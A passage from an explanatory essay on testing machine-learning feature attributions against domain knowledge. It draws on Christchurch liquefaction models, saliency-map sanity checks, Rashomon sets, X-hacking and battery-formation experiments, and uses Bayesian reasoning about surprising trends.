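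Training on images that showed only the clothing worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. It helped most when the shortcut was a square or a background, which a mask can remove, and less with the tint, which also covers the clothing. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) similarly argues that penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach a model the right ones, and that removing a known false correlation from the data is simpler and more effective. For Christchurch, this would mean correcting the doubtful labels, which is possible, but the soil's effect on a PGA reading can't be masked out.

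A penalty based on physics has worked better in one materials problem. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a growing crack in aluminium from measurements of how the surface had moved. An ordinary network tended to rely on the area along the crack, where the measurements contain artefacts. They calculated the stress around the tip with a standard fracture-mechanics formula and penalised explanations that differed from the high-stress region. They trained ten networks for each version of the target.

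| Target for the explanation | Reliability on the most unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| High-stress region, marked as yes or no | 94% |
| High-stress region, fading gradually | 67% |
| One irrelevant corner | 78% |
| Two irrelevant corners | 85% |
| No target | 86% |

Reliability here is the share of measurements in which the network marked exactly one connected patch as the crack tip, even if the patch was in the wrong place. The yes-or-no target clearly helped, but a gradual version of the same physics did worse than no guidance. The researchers could also steer explanations towards an irrelevant corner without worsening predictions on the validation data, so neither a sensible explanation nor a good validation score shows that such a penalty has worked. If the penalty was too strong, predictions got worse and rarely recovered.

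### What the lost accuracy means

A model that predicted no spreading anywhere in Christchurch would be right at 58% of the sites. Kumar's unconstrained XGBoost model beats that baseline by 24.5 percentage points, while the monotone version beats it by 11.3, so the constraints removed more than half of the model's apparent skill.

Some of that skill probably came from confounding. Kumar tested on a random fifth of the sites, which come from the same earthquake and the same districts as the training sites. If 83 of 100 strongly shaken test sites stayed in place because their soil was dense, a model that treats strong shaking as safe gets 83 right, and one that treats it as dangerous gets 17 right. In a city where strongly shaken ground is loose and 80 of 100 such sites spread, the first model would get 20 right and the second 80. Ross and colleagues warn that choosing the penalty's strength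 by validation accuracy can mislead when the validation data share the training data's confounders. They recommend raising the strength until the two parts of the loss are about equal in size.

The most strongly shaken sites in Christchurch are too few to account for the whole 13-point loss. Most of it must come from sites with weaker shaking, including those in the range where high ground and doubtful labels distort the trend.

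A large drop in performance can also be a sign that the rule is wrong. Koklev deliberately reversed his constraints, for example by forcing higher income to raise the risk of default. In XGBoost, the reversed constraints lowered AUC by 8.6% on average, while the correct ones lowered it by 0.9%. He suggests reconsidering any constraint that lowers AUC as much as a reversed one. The edited EBM for Christchurch lost 9% of its AUC, so by this standard we would have to reconsider whether shaking causes ground failure. The comparison is a useful warning, but it shows only that a rule and the data conflict, and in Christchurch there are independent reasons to suspect the data.

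The shaking rule could also be true of the ground and still be wrong to impose on a particular model. The rule describes what happens when the same site is shaken more strongly. Kumar's models have no information about soil or elevation, so two sites with the same groundwater, slope and distance may stand on very different ground. If the more strongly shaken site usually has denser soil, the best prediction from these four features falls as PGA rises. Forcing it to rise then makes the model worse at estimating damage in a repeat of the same earthquake, but more sensible for estimating what stronger shaking would do to one house. Adding the missing variable should reduce the conflict, though the cone tests that Hsiao and colleagues added in 2024 did not remove it.

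The threshold rules depend more on local judgement. Kumar set the water-table limit at 5 metres because earlier research had found that liquefaction rarely shows at the surface when groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 metres. He took the other limits from Christchurch, where no documented spreading extended 2.5 kilometres from a free face and the weakest shaking with confirmed spreading was 0.37 g. He warns that the limits are not universal and that engineers elsewhere should set their own. They may not hold for other earthquakes even in Christchurch. In September 2010, ground in Avondale spread at roughly 0.19 g.

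### Why another earthquake would be a better test

Testing on a random share of one earthquake's sites can't show whether a model's skill is real or comes from confounding. Maurer and Sanger (2025), in *Why "AI" Models for Predicting Soil Liquefaction have been Ignored*, reviewed 75 publications and found related problems. Test cases may closely resemble training cases, particularly in small datasets. More than 90% of the publications relied on overall accuracy, which depends heavily on the share of sites in the data that liquefied. That share is usually much higher in the datasets than among susceptible sites in a real earthquake, so extra false alarms like those of the edited EBM could matter more in practice than its accuracy suggests.

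Another earthquake has a different pattern of shaking, so a model can no longer use PGA to identify the same districts. The other Canterbury earthquakes would test the shaking rule most directly, because they shook the same soil by different amounts. If a constrained model was about as accurate as the unconstrained one on those earthquakes, the accuracy it lost on the February data came mostly from confounding. If it was still much less accurate, the rule might be too strict, or the method of imposing it too crude. An earthquake in another region would also test the thresholds and the effect of distance to a river.

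Limited data exist for such a test. According to Maurer and Sanger, all earthquakes outside the Canterbury sequence have produced only a few hundred high-quality case histories. If they were independent, 300 cases would be enough to detect a 13-point difference in accuracy. *Mechanics-Informed Machine Learning for Geospatial Modeling of Soil Liquefaction* (2025) scored its models on case histories from 25 earthquakes, but the models' training data already included soil tests from about 90% of those sites. A fair comparison would have to keep whole earthquakes out of training. Neither Kumar nor Hsiao and colleagues tested their corrected models on a second earthquake.

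## What if the plausible explanation is false, or the domain knowledge is wrong?

Checking an attribution against domain knowledge works only if false explanations tend to look wrong and the domain knowledge is right. But an explanation can look sensible even when the model has learned nothing, and an experiment can refute something experts believed.

### Sensible explanations of untrained networks

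In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and explained the same image again. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it could still only guess on new images. If an explanation looks the same after either change, it can't depend on what the network learned.

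Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and discards negative slopes, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomised. The map of plain slopes changed, as it should. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised, but the signs of the attributions stopped correlating with the original ones almost immediately.

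The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies a slope by each pixel's difference from the baseline. If the image is a white digit on black and the baseline is black, every background pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are. The map therefore has the shape of the digit even if the network hasn't learned to recognize digits.

SHAP values for tabular data have a similar weakness. In a linear model, they too grow with a feature's distance from its average, so a site that shook unusually hard tends to get a large SHAP value for peak ground acceleration (PGA) even if the model's weight for PGA is random. The signs can also match an expert's expectations by chance. An untrained linear model with three features, whose weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, gets all three signs right one time in eight.

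SHAP does respond to randomisation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising a model's weights changed Deep SHAP's maps. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022), a study of brain scans, shuffling the labels changed Deep SHAP's attributions more than those of most other methods. But Guided Backpropagation also responded strongly to shuffled labels in that study, although Adebayo and colleagues had rejected it.

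The outcome of these tests seems to depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) demonstrates this for the test with random weights. If a picture contains only one object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of an untrained one may both show that object. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. Passing shows that a method's output depends on the model, but the output could still be inaccurate.

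### Testing an explanation against explicit alternatives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise produce about 50 false discoveries.

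*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on explaining AI has the same problem. Its evidence on feature attribution comes from Adebayo and colleagues. Its own experiments concern probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT did much better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information was already in the words, and random layers pass some of it on.

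Their remedy is to state an alternative explanation for a finding and calculate how often it would produce a result as strong. The analyst chooses a statistic $T$, computes it for the real model, and computes it again for $B$ models built so that the alternative is true. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 4 of 99 such models reach the real model's value, $\hat p$ is 5/100. Twenty models are enough to bring $\hat p$ below 0.05 if none of them reaches the real model's value.

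For attributions, Méloux and colleagues suggest using a test statistic $T$ that measures the correlation between the attributions and the effects of actually changing the inputs. An accurate attribution method would also score well on a random network, because it would describe that network correctly, so the test could reject a perfectly faithful explanation. If the claim is about the ground, $T$ should measure the claim, for example how steeply the predicted risk falls as PGA rises.

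The choice of alternative explanation matters as much. Models trained on shuffled labels would very rarely show a reversal as strong as the one in Christchurch, but that rules out only noise. An alternative that is harder to rule out is that shaking makes no difference, and elevation and river distance determine which sites spread. Researchers could simulate labels on that assumption at the real sites, train a model on each simulated set, and count how many models predict less spreading where shaking is stronger. If many do, the reversal in the real model is poor evidence about shaking.

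### The Rashomon set

Even a finding that passes such a test may hold for only one of many possible models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes it as many models fitting the data equally well while processing them in substantially different ways. The Rashomon set is the collection of models that reach some chosen level of performance. If that level were explaining 99% of the variance, the three ocean models that gave a neighbouring cell an attribution of 0, 0.5 or −0.5 would all belong to the same set.

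Li, Wang and Barnard (2024), in *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences*, give examples from chemistry and materials science. Three models of simulated metal nanoparticles had an $R^2$ of 0.74 or 0.75. The random forest and XGBoost ranked the features similarly, but the neural network ranked them quite differently. In another example, four models predicted whether a molecule blocks an enzyme called BACE-1, with accuracies of 77 to 82%. For one molecule, the same fragment raised the prediction in some models and lowered it in others. (Those explanations came from LIME, which adds some instability of its own.)

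In the nanoparticle study, the researchers also imagined several users with different expectations. An experimental scientist, for instance, expects features that a laboratory can control to determine the particles' properties. The researchers gave each user a model trained on a different set of features, and the rankings differed greatly. This was partly inevitable, because a model that has only controllable features can't rank any other kind first. When features are chosen to match an expectation, the ranking will tend to confirm it.

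Li and colleagues propose a further step, which they didn't try. Scientists would collect many models that perform well, then use an optimisation algorithm to find the ones that best match their expectations and domain knowledge.

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) ran nearly the same search in *X-Hacking* to warn against it. The name comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and reporting only those that give a significant result. On each of 23 datasets, they trained an ordinary random forest and used SHAP to find its most important feature. Then they let automatic software try other models for an hour, looking for a more accurate one that didn't have that feature in its top three.

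In about a third of the datasets they found none. In roughly another third, almost every model more accurate than the random forest had different top features, so an honest analyst who stopped at the random forest would have published an unusual ranking without searching for one. Some of these differences may be sampling noise, because SHAP used only 50 background cases.

The direction of a feature's effect could also change. In a heart disease dataset, the original model and some alternatives showed predicted risk rising with a patient's height or showed no clear trend, while several more accurate models showed it falling. An analyst could have published a model showing either direction and defended it by its accuracy. Sharma and colleagues wrote software that searched for accuracy and the desired explanation together. In the datasets where a suitable model was available, the software took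 six minutes on average to find one.

### Sound use of prior knowledge, or confirmation bias?

Choosing a model because its explanation agrees with domain knowledge can be reasonable. *Position* (2024), which advocates using explanations to question models, lists compatibility with domain knowledge as a legitimate basis for choosing within the Rashomon set. In the prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues, for example, models that agreed with clinicians' expectations about cancer stage predicted just as well as the others, so a hospital has good reason to prefer a model that agrees.

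Presenting that model's SHAP plot as evidence that advanced stage lowers survival would be confirmation bias, because the model was chosen for agreeing with that belief and the plot could not have shown anything else.

Searching several models for an expected trend can remove almost all the evidence that finding it would provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of equally accurate models show the trend if the mechanism behind it is real, and 30% show it if the mechanism isn't. Seeing the trend in one model chosen in advance multiplies the odds that the mechanism is real by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Now suppose the analyst trains ten models, treated as independent for simplicity, and reports whichever shows the trend. At least one will almost certainly show it if the mechanism is real, but the probability is still $1-0.7^{10}\approx97\%$ if it isn't, so the odds go up by only about 3%.

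A reader can't tell from the published plot which of these happened. The analyst should therefore write down the expectation beforehand, then report how many models they trained and how many showed the trend. *Position* also mentions model class reliance, the range of a feature's importance across the Rashomon set. A similar range for the slope would be more useful. If it includes both negative and positive values, the data don't settle the direction, and choosing the model with the expected sign adds knowledge that isn't in the data. If every accurate model has the unexpected sign, as in Christchurch, no plausible model is equally accurate, and imposing the rule goes against the data.

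Selecting explanations that agree with current knowledge can also keep scientists from noticing relationships that nobody has recognised yet, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### A surprise that survived an experiment

The best documented example comes from battery manufacturing. A factory gives each new lithium-ion battery a first charge, called formation, which uses up some of the lithium to build a protective layer on the negative electrode. Manufacturers generally charge slowly, at low currents, because they expect this to produce the most robust layer, according to Chui's 2024 article for the SLAC laboratory in California, *Researchers discover a surprising way to jump-start battery performance*.

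Dozens of factors affect battery formation, too many to test in every combination. A team from SLAC, Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute used machine learning to find the most important ones, and was surprised that only current and temperature stood out. The study covered 186 cells and 62 ways of carrying out the first charge (Cui et al., 2024, *Data-driven analysis of battery formation reveals the role of electrode utilization*).

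The direction of the effect was surprising too. A first charge at high current took 20 minutes instead of 10 hours and lengthened the average battery's life by 50%. It also used up about 30% of the lithium, compared with 9% under the usual methods, which sounds harmful. The researchers explain that the positive electrode starts out full of lithium, and losing more of it in the first charge leaves room for the electrode to work more efficiently afterwards.

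The experiments make this convincing. Because the researchers set the current themselves, a hidden property of the cells is unlikely to explain the longer life. They could also describe what had changed inside the electrodes. A ranking of features alone would not have supported either conclusion.

This still isn't quite a case of an attribution overturning a mechanism. Chui describes the method only as "scientific machine learning", without mentioning SHAP. The ranking showed that current mattered, which nobody had denied, and the team used it to decide where to look. Recent studies had already suggested that fast charging does no harm, so the old belief was weakening. Although the result contradicts the reasoning behind the usual practice, Chui doesn't report that any manufacturer has changed its process.

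In another battery study, measurements revealed a surprise and feature attributions then helped to interpret it. In *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* (2024), Geslin, Xu and colleagues discharged batteries unevenly, as driving does, instead of at the constant current that laboratories normally use. At the same average current, the batteries lasted for up to 38% more full cycles. Explainable machine learning then pointed to slow pulses of current and ageing with time as important factors. Geslin told Technology Networks that battery engineers had assumed use ages a battery much more than time does, and that the reverse is true for ordinary car owners.

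*Position* cites Wong and colleagues (2023), who used explanations of a neural network to discover a new class of antibiotics. That is a success for explanation methods, but finding a new antibiotic doesn't require any accepted mechanism to be wrong. None of the three cases involves a SHAP value that contradicted well-established physics and turned out to be right.

### How far should a surprise move an expert?

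Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh an unexpected trend against prior knowledge. Some surprises don't need weighing, because a suppressor explains them without contradicting anything, as breakfast did in the diabetes example. For the rest, let $W$ mean that the expert's expectation is wrong and the real effect runs the other way, and let $R$ mean that a model shows the reversed trend. Then

$$\frac{P(W\mid R)}{P(\text{not }W\mid R)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not }W)}\times\frac{P(R\mid W)}{P(R\mid\text{not }W)}$$

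The last denominator is the rate of spurious reversals, or how often a model shows the wrong direction when the expert is right. Suppose this rate is 20%, and a model shows the reversal 80% of the time when the expert is wrong. A reversal then multiplies the odds that the expert is wrong by 4. If the spurious rate were 2%, it would multiply them by 40. The table applies both factors to the invented confidences from the list of expectations for lateral spreading.

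| Feature | Chance the expectation is wrong, before | After a reversal, 20% spurious | After a reversal, 2% spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGA | 1% | 4% | 29% |
| Groundwater depth | 5% | 17% | 68% |
| Distance to the river | 10% | 31% | 82% |
| Elevation | 40% | 73% | 96% |

The same SHAP plot should change an expert's mind about elevation but barely change their belief about shaking (PGA). A reversal for PGA would be more likely real than not only if the rate of spurious reversals were below about 0.8%. Nobody knows this rate for field data, but the errors in the Christchurch, landslide and pneumonia models give little reason to think it is that low. Researchers could estimate it for a particular kind of dataset by counting how often models get the direction wrong for features whose direction nobody doubts.

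More models of the same data don't help much, because the same errors in the data can affect all of them. Multiplying the odds by 4 for each of the three kinds of model that showed the reversal in Christchurch would raise the 1% to 39%, which is too high because the second and third models add very little evidence.

An independent experiment provides much stronger evidence. Suppose a test of the same ground under different levels of shaking would show a reversal 80% of the time if the expectation about PGA were wrong, and 1% of the time if it were right. Finding a reversal would multiply the odds that the expectation is wrong by 80, raising the probability from 4% to 76%. In the battery case, doubts about slow charging were already reasonable, so even weak evidence from a model justified an experiment.

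### Laws and rules of thumb

The prior should depend on what kind of knowledge the attribution contradicts. Conservation laws are almost certain to hold, so no attribution from a model of field data should make us doubt them. If more water leaves a river catchment in a year than fell on it as rain and snow, a hydrologist looks for water from storage, an underground inflow or a faulty gauge, and doesn't consider that water came from nothing.

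But a conservation law applies to a complete balance and rarely determines whether a single feature should raise or lower a prediction. In winter, heavy snowfall may coincide with low river flow because the snow stays on the ground until spring. A model that lowers its forecast of today's flow when precipitation is high can be right without violating conservation of mass.

Many other expectations hold only when other conditions are fixed. The shaking rule, for example, doesn't cover comparisons between sites with different soils. If a model lacks the soil data, reversals may be nearly as common when the expectation is right as when it is wrong. If they occur 75% of the time when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, a reversal multiplies the odds that the expectation about PGA is wrong by only 1.07, which raises the probability from 1% to 1.1%. The expert can then accept that the reversed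 association exists in the data while learning almost nothing from it about the effect of shaking.

Rules of thumb are the domain knowledge most open to revision, often because they combine a mechanism with an unstated assumption. The rule of charging new batteries slowly rested on the claim that slow charging builds a better protective layer, and on the assumption that this layer largely determines how long the battery lasts. The claim may well be true, but the experiments showed that battery life also depends on how much lithium is left in the positive electrode, which the rule ignored.
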